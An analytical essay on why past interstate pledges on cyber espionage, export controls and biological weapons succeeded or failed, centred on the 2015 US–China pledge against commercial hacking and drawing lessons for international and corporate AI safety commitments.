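# Why past cyber and technology pledges between states failed, and what that means for AI safety commitments

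## What a pledge is and how to tell whether it was kept

States sometimes promise one another restraint in technologies that are hard for outsiders to monitor. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Forty-two states coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Since 1987 members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories and research. Some states kept their promises, while others complied only formally. Detected intrusions fell after the 2015 pledge, though analysts still disagree about why.

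Governments now want similar promises about artificial intelligence. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describes the understanding in two ways. He says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the first promise would cover software that reroutes a supply convoy. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

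Companies make such promises too. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). To learn which earlier promises worked, anyone drafting or judging such a text has to establish what kind of promise each one was, whether the parties kept it, and whether it changed anything.

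### Kinds of commitment

A pledge is a public promise to behave in a certain way. Unlike a treaty, it is not legally binding, so a government that breaks a pledge incurs no legal responsibility towards the other parties, though it may still damage its reputation or face retaliation.

It can be hard to tell from the text whether an agreement is legally binding. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on this question. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented the draft as chair of the drafting committee. The test is whether the participants meant to bind themselves. The title does not settle this, since a "memorandum of understanding" may be a treaty. Even a clause that declares the text non-binding is only "normally sufficient", because other clauses may contradict it, such as one that sets up a procedure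 for settling disputes.

The Commission's draft covers states and international organisations but not private entities. A company's promise to a government is therefore a pledge but not an international agreement of any kind, and only domestic law can give it legal force. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

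In an export-control arrangement, states agree on a list of goods, and each state controls its own exports of them under its own laws. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, participants control everything on a munitions list and a second list of civilian goods with military uses. For destinations outside the group, they report every six months on their arms transfers and on their transfers and refusals of certain goods on the second list. The decision to allow or refuse a particular sale remains the "sole responsibility" of each state. This rule, national discretion, lets each member decide how, or whether, to apply what the group agreed.

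A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information or contacts meant to reduce suspicion without limiting capabilities. The biological declarations are the standard example. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Confidence Building Measures* lists their subjects: laboratories and defence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Filling in every form accurately does not require a state to give up any capability, because the ban on weapons is in the treaty itself.

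Hotlines also belong in this category, and they show that a measure may be of little use in practice. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US Secretary of Defense tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who recounted this in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, expects that a hotline for AI incidents could fail in the same way.

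Of the three older commitments, only the 2015 pledge is bilateral. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the biological declarations have many members, which limits the comparison. When one of two parties cheats, the other knows whom to retaliate against. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, quoted in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), points out that retaliation in a large group often harms members who did nothing wrong.

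The three belong together because they all involve monitoring dual-use technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American rules on such goods, defines a dual-use item in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the Export Administration Regulations) as one that has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. A fermenter, for example, can grow a vaccine or a pathogen. The permitted and forbidden uses look much alike from outside, so an observer who has counted the equipment still does not know what its owner is doing with it.

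### Features of the text

Five features of a commitment affect whether anyone can tell whether a party has kept it, and what happens if the party has not. Suppose two states want to keep AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, out of each other's power grids. The clauses below are invented.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | "Neither side will use AI agents irresponsibly against the other's infrastructure." | "Neither government will direct or knowingly allow an AI agent to enter a computer that controls electricity supply on the other's territory, for any purpose." |
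| Monitoring | "The sides will share information as appropriate." | "A side that finds such an intrusion will send its network logs to a joint panel of engineers within 10 days. The panel will rule within 60 days on whether a breach occurred." |
| Reciprocity | "The sides will act in a spirit of mutual respect." | "If the panel finds a breach, the injured side may withhold its own logs until the intruder has left the network." |
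| Enforcement | "The sides will regard any breach with serious concern." | "A side in breach will pay for repairs and lose access to the other's advanced chips for six months." |
| Scheduled review | "The sides may revisit this text." | "Officials will meet every March and September, publish the number of open complaints and update the definition of an AI agent." |

A pledge is specific to the extent that an outsider can tell from its text whether a given act breaks it. The words "for any purpose" matter a good deal in the strong clause because they remove the need to judge intent. The 2015 pledge covered only theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so whether stealing a file broke it depended on what the thief wanted the file for. Kimmel remarks that neither government trusts the other to judge intent. Numerical targets don't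 entirely remove the difficulty. Meyer's *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014) points out that a promise to cut emissions by a fixed percentage still needs agreement on how to measure emissions and what counts as cutting them.

Monitoring is any gathering of information, by a party or an outsider, about whether the parties keep a commitment. Verification is monitoring that follows agreed procedures and leads to a judgement on compliance. In the invented clause, the logs are monitoring, and the panel's ruling makes it verification. Hacking cases also require attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act.

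Many commitments stop at monitoring. The Biological Weapons Convention gives its members no formal means of assessing whether a laboratory's work complies, and states added yearly declarations to compensate, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). The White House Accord goes further on paper, with an internal team to check each company's controls and an outside auditor to check them again. But according to Mascellino, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. That falls short of giving the government or the public a judgement they could rely on.

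Reciprocity means that each side's restraint or disclosure depends on the other's, and that either side can withdraw its own in response to a breach. Breaking off contact over an unrelated dispute is different. China suspended military and climate talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The suspension was not a response to a breach in those talks, so it gave neither side a reason to behave better within them.

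Enforcement means imposing a penalty for a breach, whether the parties write the penalty into the commitment or threaten it separately. Scholars disagree about how much it matters. One group, which Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, holds that states break agreements mostly because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or circumstances change, and that openness and help work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that these agreements required little, so states had little reason to cheat. They argue that when a promise requires a real sacrifice, the punishment must at least offset what a state would gain by cheating.

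A scheduled review is a fixed date on which the parties must look at how the commitment is working. The 2015 pledge provided for this through a high-level dialogue that was to meet twice a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, the dialogue was to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for information and assistance about malicious hacking. Reviewing those responses is useful, but it is different from checking whether either government was still stealing trade secrets.

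### Compliance and effect

Compliance is conduct that matches the words of a commitment, whatever caused it. A commitment's effect is the difference between actual conduct and what it would have been without the commitment. Suppose a state closes a weapons laboratory in 2020 because the money has run out, and in 2022 promises never to operate one. It complies from the first day, but the promise has had no effect because the laboratory was already closed.

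This distinction is familiar in the study of treaties. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of whaling. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect but the treaties had almost no effect. Russia was in a similar position under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels, before the Soviet economy collapsed, and Meyer observes that the collapse had already produced huge reductions by the time Russia ratified.

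In remarks reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Barack Obama said that the US government does not engage in cyber espionage for commercial gain, and then announced the 2015 pledge that the US and Chinese governments would both refrain from it. If that was true, the United States could comply without changing anything, and whether the pledge had any effect depends entirely on whether it changed China's behavior.

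Cases like these are probably common, because states choose which promises to make and rarely spend years negotiating ones they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compare them to school orchestras that lose rehearsal time and switch to easier pieces. A listener who counts only wrong notes will conclude that rehearsals make no difference. To correct for this, they propose looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Without an estimate of depth, a long list of kept promises is weak evidence that anything about their design worked.

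A promise can also affect behaviour even when it is broken. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose within months from 2 to 5 per cent, although Raustiala notes that most of them came from out of state. Meyer adds that a state may break a rule it still cares about in order to push for an interpretation that suits it better.

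A pledge's effect is hard to measure because nobody observes what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes, which are the level of the conduct when the parties signed and a projection of the trend before that. Which one is used can change the result. Suppose companies in one country detected 60 intrusions a month from the other country two years before a pledge, 50 a month one year before, 40 at signature and 30 a year later. The pledge removed ten intrusions a month if measured against the level at signature, but none if measured against the trend, which already projected a fall to 30. Both figures count only detected intrusions, so a switch to stealthier methods would look like restraint.

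A better test is what Raustiala calls a natural experiment, in which one thing changes while the rest stays much the same, as when one American state changes a law and its neighbours do not. A pledge between two great powers cannot be tested this way, because there is no comparable pair that made no pledge. The remaining option is to trace who gave which orders, when, and what other pressures they were under at the time.

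### How commitments fail

A commitment can fail openly when a state withdraws from it, even if the state complied until the day it left. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934 and went on to build without limit. *AI Dialogue with China*, a May 2026 commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, treats this as a warning because the remaining members had spent years planning their fleets around limits that their rival no longer recognised.

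In a hidden breach, by contrast, the party stays in the agreement and appears to comply while secretly continuing the banned activity. The Soviet Union did this when it built a vast biological weapons programme after signing the convention that banned such weapons. Hidden breaches can mislead scholars as well as rivals. The near-perfect compliance with whaling quotas was partly an illusion if, as later evidence suggested, the Soviet Union exceeded them and falsified its catch data.

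The R Street Institute traces both failures to the same causes, the difficulty of verification and how little a state loses by defecting, and concludes that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but accept no constraints. This explanation fits the Soviet case far better than the Japanese one. Battleships are large and easy to count, as the institute itself implies when it complains that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Better inspection would not have kept Japan in the treaty. A long notice period, or a right to resume building as soon as Japan announced that it was leaving, might have helped the other parties.

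The remaining way a pledge can fail is displacement, where the parties comply with the wording but the harm moves elsewhere. The R Street Institute touches on this when it says the naval treaty "merely reorganized the competition." The treaty capped total tonnage for battleships and aircraft carriers but not for cruisers, so the navies built cruisers. A government bound by the 2015 wording could likewise stop stealing designs for its manufacturers but steal the same designs for its defence ministry.

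Precise drafting can encourage displacement. With the strong clause on power grids, an outsider can tell exactly what counts as a breach, but both governments can also see that gas pipelines, water works and hospitals are not covered.

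## The 2015 US–China pledge against commercial hacking

Outsiders can rarely count acts of espionage, so they can rarely tell whether a promise to spy less made any difference. The 2015 pledge is a partial exception because FireEye, an American security company, recorded Chinese break-ins for the two and a half years before Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced it and for the eight months after. The number of break-ins fell steeply, but most of the fall came before the announcement.

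### The pressure before the summit

In February 2013 Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later bought, traced years of theft from businesses to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. American officials had long complained about such theft, and now they could point to published evidence. Obama planned to raise the issue with Xi at a summit in June. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), Edward Snowden's leaks about American hacking came out around the same time and weakened Obama's position.

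The US government then tried punishment. On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the unit with spying on six American organisations in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. According to *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, these were the first charges of their kind against anyone working for a state. China responded by suspending the cyber working group the two governments had set up a year earlier. In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order letting the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it held responsible for serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain.

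That summer the US government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the files of federal employees, and taken some 22 million records. American officials blamed China, but the pledge they were seeking from Xi would not have forbidden this kind of hacking. In testimony to Congress, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, treated the breach as a state gathering intelligence for its own use (Porter, 2017, *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*).

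By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that the administration had begun to prepare sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". Chinese police reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at American request before Xi arrived, and Xi told an audience in Seattle that his government would not steal commercial secrets or encourage others to. The two presidents announced the pledge at the White House on 25 September. The sanctions order stayed in force, and Obama pointed to it when asked whether China's steps satisfied him. The pledge contained no penalty, so any enforcement would have to come from other measures.

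### What the wording left open

The pledge is one sentence in a White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), which also covers ivory, Afghanistan and Mandarin lessons. The two sides agreed that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or ...".

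Soon afterwards, in Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack?*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich suggested four ways China could accept that sentence and still keep acquiring American companies' secrets. Each depends on different words in the sentence.

The two sides may have understood "government" differently. Before the visit, Xi had told the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese government did not steal commercial secrets "in any form". Bejtlich suggests that this could be consistent with Mandiant's evidence if Xi does not count the army or the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, as part of the government. Under that definition, Unit 61398 could continue as before without breaking the pledge. It is hard to believe that Xi excluded the ministry, because the fact sheet lists it among the bodies that would represent China in the follow-up talks. The army is not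 on that list, and Rollins and colleagues report that some observers doubted whether the pledge reflected the army's intentions.

The word "knowingly" matters because many of the hackers are not officials. FireEye describes a mix of soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with varying amounts of state support. If a contractor steals a design for the ministry and then sells a copy to a manufacturer, the government has broken the pledge only if officials knew about the sale. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, argues in The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) that "knowingly" may have encouraged China to put more distance between its officials and its hackers.

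The pledge covered only "cyber-enabled" theft, which left out every other way of obtaining secrets. Bejtlich thought China might recruit more insiders or buy more companies. At the time, Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip company, was rumoured to be planning a $23 billion bid for the American chipmaker Micron. He thought American companies would still be better off if China shifted to human spies, because a person who has to walk into a factory is easier to catch than one at a keyboard in Shanghai.

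Most of the later argument has been about intent. The United States spies on foreign companies too, for instance to uncover bribery, but says it does not pass what it learns to American firms. Bejtlich imagined China adopting the same defence. Kania points out that the United States has hacked Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, and that Beijing could cite these as precedents. FireEye's analysts often found intruders taking files, such as designs for navigation equipment, that would be equally useful to an army and a manufacturer. The analysts could not tell which purpose the thief had without seeing where the files ended up.

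Xi described the pledge at the press conference without mentioning intent. In the White House's translation, he said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties". Taken literally, his wording would also forbid stealing the designs of a fighter aircraft from a defence contractor, which the written pledge allows.

The intent clause did contain a concession. Rollins and colleagues thought China seemed to have accepted, for the first time, the American distinction between hacking for national security and hacking for commercial benefit. Critics of the 2014 charges had said few other countries would recognise that distinction.

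Bejtlich also listed what the pledge did not protect at all: dissidents, universities, newspapers, think tanks, and each side's government and military networks. Power grids and other critical infrastructure were also unprotected, because in the fact sheet the two governments only welcomed a United Nations expert report on the subject and did not promise to follow it. He included companies in third countries on the list, though the pledge does not specify whose intellectual property it covers.

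By Obama's account, the United States already complied with the pledge, and Xi's denials implied that China did too. If both were right, neither government had to change anything.

### The dialogue and the hotline

The twice-yearly dialogue was to begin by the end of 2015, with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security leading the US side. Either country could ask the other to investigate a hacker on its territory or collect evidence, and a hotline would handle problems with these requests.

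The two sides met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists the results. Officials agreed on guidelines for making and answering requests, planned a joint exercise, set up a contact point with its own email address and began keeping a status report on open cases. They also took down some fake websites and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). A separate group of experts met in May 2016 to discuss norms. China's Ministry of Public Security said in August 2016 that the hotline was running.

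China also reported that it had arrested hackers over the breach of the personnel office, which it called a crime and not an act of state. Chua counts this as a rare admission that the hackers were Chinese. The case also shows the limits of police cooperation as a check on governments, since China was investigating a theft that American officials attributed to the Chinese state.

American officials did discuss the pledge itself at the meetings. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) quotes Suzanne Spaulding of the Department of Homeland Security, who led the delegation to Beijing in June 2016, as saying that her side raised it in every conversation and told the Chinese it was watching. But the fact sheet did not give the ministers the job of deciding whether either government had kept its word.

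The talks then lapsed. In December 2017, Chua still thought both governments were committed to them under Donald Trump. By July 2018, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was relaying word from officials in Beijing that senior Americans wanted to resume a dialogue. The State Department told Charlie Mitchell only that it would pursue talks "when appropriate" (*State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, 2018).

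### What FireEye counted

In its June 2016 study, FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in the interests of the Chinese state. It found 262 compromises over almost three and a half years, counting only successful remote intrusions into a victim's network. American organisations suffered 182 of them. The other 80 were spread over 25 other countries and territories, and one hit a Chinese conglomerate. The evidence came from FireEye's investigations for hacked clients, its monitoring service and data that its products sent back.

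The analysts placed a group in China by combining many small clues, such as the language settings in its malicious software, its working hours, its tools and its choice of victims. Any one of these could be deliberately misleading. The analysts were confident about the location but much less confident about who gave the orders.

FireEye published its monthly totals only as a graph, without the numbers, so everyone who cites them has estimated the values by eye. In *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, Adam Segal describes a fall from 60 in February 2013 to under 10 in May 2016. Other readers have estimated the values for the months in between.

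| Month | Active compromises (approximate) | Reading by | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review | Peak of the graph |
| December 2014 | 35 | Chua | Seven months after the charges against the five officers |
| August 2015 | 15 | Chua | Press reports of planned sanctions |
| September 2015 | 10 | Chua | The pledge |
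| May 2016 | 3 | Chua | Last month of data |

On these readings, the monthly total fell by 57 between the first month and the last, and 50 of that fall had occurred by the month of the pledge. Press coverage obscured this timing. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) opened by reporting that China appeared to be keeping its promise, then gave a fall of 90 per cent over two years, although the promise was only nine months old.

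September 2015 may be the wrong month to measure from, however. FireEye noticed an extra dip just before Xi's visit and suggested that someone in China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. If so, the negotiations were already changing behaviour before the pledge. In an essay in The Cipher Brief, FireEye put the number of active operations before the pledge at about two dozen, presumably counting from a month before the dip. A drop from two dozen to a handful is much larger than one from 10 to 3.

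FireEye must have counted a long-running intrusion again in every month that it lasted, because five months at 60 would already exceed the total of 262. The monthly figure could therefore fall because there were fewer new break-ins or because victims found and ejected intruders sooner. The last part of the graph is also probably the least complete, since some intrusions go unnoticed for months. FireEye describes one group that entered an American technology company in August 2015 and was still there the following March. Any similar intrusion that nobody had found by June 2016 is missing from the count.

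The graph also covers more than the conduct that the pledge forbade. It counts intrusions into public bodies as well as companies, and it includes intrusions where the analysts saw nothing stolen. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their victims included four semiconductor firms or their suppliers, an American healthcare organisation and an American aerospace company. One group had first entered a software company in 2012, and in 2014 it packaged up the company's files on navigation projects, apparently to remove them. It returned in early 2016 and looked at files from one of those projects, but took nothing. The group may have been showing restraint, or it may already have had what it needed.

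### Private companies as monitors

Bejtlich had predicted that security companies would do most of the public verification, because the US government would say little. The companies did the monitoring, but there was no agreed procedure for using their findings to judge compliance.

Porter, who was FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, argues that security companies helped the pledge last. He thinks a few ambiguous incidents could have dominated American politics without published proof that hacking was falling. More than half of the 500 largest American companies were FireEye customers, which gave it a wide view of hacking against American business. He concedes that it could have missed thefts from companies that bought no outside protection, or from the foreign subsidiaries and partners of American firms. But he considers it almost certain that some security company or victim would have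 noticed if hacking had continued on the old scale.

FireEye's report of a decline in Chinese hacking went against its commercial interest, since security companies benefit from finding threats and advertising that they can. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off roughly a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and of the CIA also said in 2016 that Chinese hacking had declined. Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike, a rival company, had reported continuing intrusions in October 2015, but a year later he called the decline the biggest success his field had had in 30 years.

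So the fall itself is fairly well established. But the pledge depended on the purpose of an intrusion, and Porter acknowledges that companies are better at identifying the country behind one than at working out its purpose. Sometimes they do not know which files the hackers took and have to infer the motive from who was hacked.

### Did the pledge speed up the fall?

Chua made the most detailed attempt to separate the pledge's effect from the existing trend. He rebuilt FireEye's graph by eye and compared the nine months up to August 2015 with the nine months from September. Active compromises fell from 35 to 15 (57 per cent) in the first period and from 10 to 3 (70 per cent) in the second. He concluded that the pledge had accelerated a decline that was already under way.

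Those percentages are weak evidence that the decline accelerated. If the true figure for May 2016 was 5 and not 3, the second drop becomes 50 per cent and the acceleration disappears. An error of two is easy to make on a graph whose vertical axis runs to 80. In absolute numbers the decline slowed, and Chua's own fitted line is only a little over a third as steep after the pledge as before it.

He also found that the monthly totals varied less after September 2015, and took this as a sign that the pledge had stabilised China's behaviour. But some of that change would have appeared whatever caused the totals to fall, because totals that never rise above about 10 cannot swing by 20 from one month to the next, as the earlier ones sometimes did.

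To check FireEye against an independent source, Chua used Hackmageddon, a blog on which the security engineer Paolo Passeri logs cyberattacks reported worldwide. The monthly average rose from 73 attacks in 2014 to 85 in 2015 (16 per cent), but only to 88.5 in 2016 (4 per cent). Chua reasoned that less Chinese hacking could explain the slowdown if everyone else's behaviour had stayed the same. That is a large assumption, and Passeri's totals do not separate Chinese attacks from the rest. The trend lines also fitted the data so badly that Chua's own main conclusion was "uncertainty".

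Evidence from other companies supports his case better. Symantec reported in 2017 that detections of Chinese espionage software had dropped considerably after the pledge. Porter cites an internal FireEye study by Sarah Geary and Parnian Najafi, who saw a dramatic decrease in Chinese targeting of companies working on genetics after September 2015. China's plans for 2016 to 2020 treated genetics as important, so a loss of interest is a less likely explanation for the decrease, though Porter gives no figures for it.

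### Rival explanations

The timing fits the view that American punishment caused the decline. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, just after the United States charged the five officers. Matt Tait, a security consultant, marked American measures on FireEye's graph, and they coincide with the main turns in the curve. FireEye thinks Beijing probably took the charges and the threat of sanctions much more seriously than the many Americans who at first doubted they would have any effect.

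Xi's campaign against corruption was under way at the same time. Many army hackers used equipment they had built for official work to steal for private customers after hours. According to the 2014 indictment, a state-owned company "hired" Unit 61398 to build it a secret database of corporate intelligence. Some groups that attacked American companies also attacked Chinese ones. This side work embarrassed Xi and threatened his efforts to control the army. In January 2015, investigators opened cases against 16 senior officers for various kinds of graft. Lewis told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the pledge because it wanted a modern army and less corruption. On that view, Xi gave up commercial hacking that had benefited individual units and companies far more than it had benefited China.

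Military reform is a weaker explanation for the early part of the decline. Xi moved the army's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, three months after the pledge, when most of the decline had already happened, though preparations for the reform may have had some effect earlier. The reform better explains why the numbers stayed low afterwards, since the new force had orders to concentrate on military operations.

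American pressure and Xi's own aims can both be part of the explanation, and Segal gives weight to each. Mandiant and the Justice Department had shown the world, and possibly Xi, what some Chinese officers were doing on the side. The essay in The Cipher Brief concludes that the pledge "locked in a trend" because China agreed to stop doing what it no longer wanted to do.

The hackers may instead have become harder to detect. Greg Austin, who wrote a book on Chinese cyber policy, thinks they moved from copying everything on a network to taking selected files. A hacker who copies a whole server to get a weapons design also takes any price lists stored there, and an investigator may record this as commercial espionage. More selective theft would then reduce the number of recorded cases even if nobody had decided to spare American businesses. Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland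 Security, imagined that Beijing had told the hackers to keep stealing what was worth stealing, but less obviously.

Chua looked for signs that the hackers had become more skilled and found none. One group, APT3, was still relying on old flaws in Internet Explorer and Flash in 2016, and another, APT10, had added a publicly available program to its own tools. This is weak evidence against stealth, since investigators can study only the groups they have detected. Porter's point about scale is a better reply, because stealth can hide some thefts but probably not dozens at a time.

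Some of the hacking shifted to targets in other countries. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese intrusions into Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016. One of the groups FireEye tracked appeared to stop targeting American organisations but continued to break into servers in the United States, probably to use them for attacks elsewhere. Between 2015 and March 2016 it broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

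*Hacking for ca$h* (2018), published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, summarises a review of the pledge and two agreements modelled on it. In the review's section on the United States, Segal found that some of China's commercial espionage passed from the army to units connected with the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers are reportedly much better at covering their tracks. On this account, the fall in hacking was real but lasted only until the ministry had taken over.

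The pledge probably had a small effect. It may explain the dip in the summer of 2015 and the lack of a quick rebound, although the agencies that might have caused a rebound were busy reorganising in 2016. It cannot explain the 2014 decline.

### Copies of the pledge

China made a similar promise to Britain a month after the summit. In November 2015 the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, endorsed the same norm. Germany also obtained its own version of the pledge, as did Australia and Canada in 2017.

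In July 2018 Christopher Painter, formerly the top cyber official at the State Department, told Mitchell that keeping the pledge would still make sense for China even if its trade dispute with Washington got worse, partly because China had made similar pledges to so many other countries. Within months American officials were saying that China had broken its pledge to the United States.

ASPI's review found China clearly or probably in breach in all three countries it examined: the United States, Germany and Australia. Its published summary offers less support for the findings on Germany and Australia. For Germany, it cites an industry survey in which 53 per cent of companies reported cyber espionage from any source. For Australia, it cites an attack on a university, which may not have been commercial, and a mining company theft that became public in 2012, before China had made a pledge to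 Australia.

### The findings of breach

The first well-documented apparent breach came in 2017, when American prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals linked to Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. The hacking continued until May 2017. According to the indictment, the Trimble technology had no military applications, which ruled out the usual excuse that such hacking serves national security. Kania identifies Boyusec with the hacking group APT3 and says it seems to have been a contractor for the Ministry of State Security.

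The charges left open whether the Chinese state itself was responsible. Painter told Mitchell that the case would be a real concern if the US government could show that the state had acted, not just people "associated" with it. Kania herself, in April 2018, found few intrusions since 2015 that clearly violated the pledge's wording. She thought the pledge had left China room to continue hacking, and that China had used that room.

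In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative finished an investigation of Chinese trade practices. In a memorandum in the Federal Register (2018), Trump summarised its finding that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks, and that these intrusions gave the Chinese government access to trade secrets, technical data and negotiating positions. He then ordered the Trade Representative to act on tariffs. The finding covered theft for military modernisation as well as theft for economic development, although only theft for economic development could break the pledge. Mitchell reports that the Boyusec case was the investigators' only specific example from after 2015.

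Other American officials gave a milder account that year. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) described Chinese activity as lower than before the pledge. Most operations that investigators had detected against private companies targeted defence contractors or technology and communications firms whose products support government and private networks. Lewis said in July that most people thought the pledge was holding.

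In November a reporter asked Rob Joyce of the NSA whether China was violating the pledge. "We think they are," he replied, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. He added that the question was not black and white and that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, but that China was now well outside the bounds of the agreement. Because the pledge ruled out all commercial theft, a government that cut its commercial hacking by nine-tenths would still be in breach. In a note on the ASPI review, Segal argued that Washington should look at the economic damage rather than the number of attacks.

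On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking as members of APT10, and alleged that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin. The Boyusec charges had not alleged a link to the state. APT10 had broken into companies that run computer systems for other businesses, which could have given it access to the networks of thousands of their customers. Kania had already noted that some of APT10's targets were in industries favoured by China's five-year plan.

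Chinese officials have always rejected these accusations. The foreign ministry called Mandiant's findings "unfounded" in 2013. After Joyce's remarks, its spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said the American claims "lack factual basis". When the Trade Representative repeated its charges that month, another spokesman referred reporters to a government paper on how China protects intellectual property. Beijing also describes China as a leading victim of hacking and cites Snowden's documents as proof of American hypocrisy. Since 2023 it has also published its own reports disputing American accusations, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook*.

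### Why Washington did not use the pledge to complain

Mitchell reports that as of July 2018 the US government had not publicly used any tool connected with the pledge to signal a breach. Painter named two available tools, a formal notice of violation and sanctions. The government may have complained in private, and the State Department says it raised hacking with China at every level.

Part of the explanation is that the pledge provided few ways to respond to a suspected violation. The hotline was for police requests, and the ministers reviewed how well each side had answered them. A formal notice would have gone to the accused government, and nobody else could have ruled on it. To make the accusation convincing, American officials would have had to show what Chinese officials knew and intended, probably by revealing intelligence sources.

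Trade law was easier to use because the Trade Representative could investigate, reach a finding and recommend tariffs without China's agreement. It could also combine hacking with other complaints about Chinese industrial policy, and did not have to prove a breach of the 2015 wording. But tariffs imposed for many reasons are a poor way to enforce one promise. China could not have had them lifted by stopping commercial hacking alone, so the tariffs gave it little reason to stop.

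The sanctions order that had helped persuade Xi to negotiate played a smaller part than its drafters had suggested. Rollins and colleagues found that the Treasury had named nobody under it by October 2015. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) still urged Congress to make the Treasury use it against Chinese entities involved in stealing intellectual property.

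### Commercial theft and other hacking since then

By most Western accounts, Chinese groups still steal commercial secrets, but recent writing deals more with their methods and targets than with how often they do it. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, describes state-sponsored groups that now route their traffic through large anonymising networks and use victims' own software against them to leave little trace. It attributes this change partly to the army's restructuring and partly to public exposure by Western governments and companies. If that is right, the hackers learned to avoid detection partly from the same monitoring that documented the fall in 2016. A count like FireEye's would be harder to trust today.

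The Strategist's *Evolving China-based cyberwarfare demands greater regional resilience* lists energy, finance and health care among the hackers' targets. The aims it lists include stealing intellectual property, gathering strategic intelligence and surveilling particular groups. A single intrusion into a hospital company could serve all of these, but only some of those aims would break the pledge.

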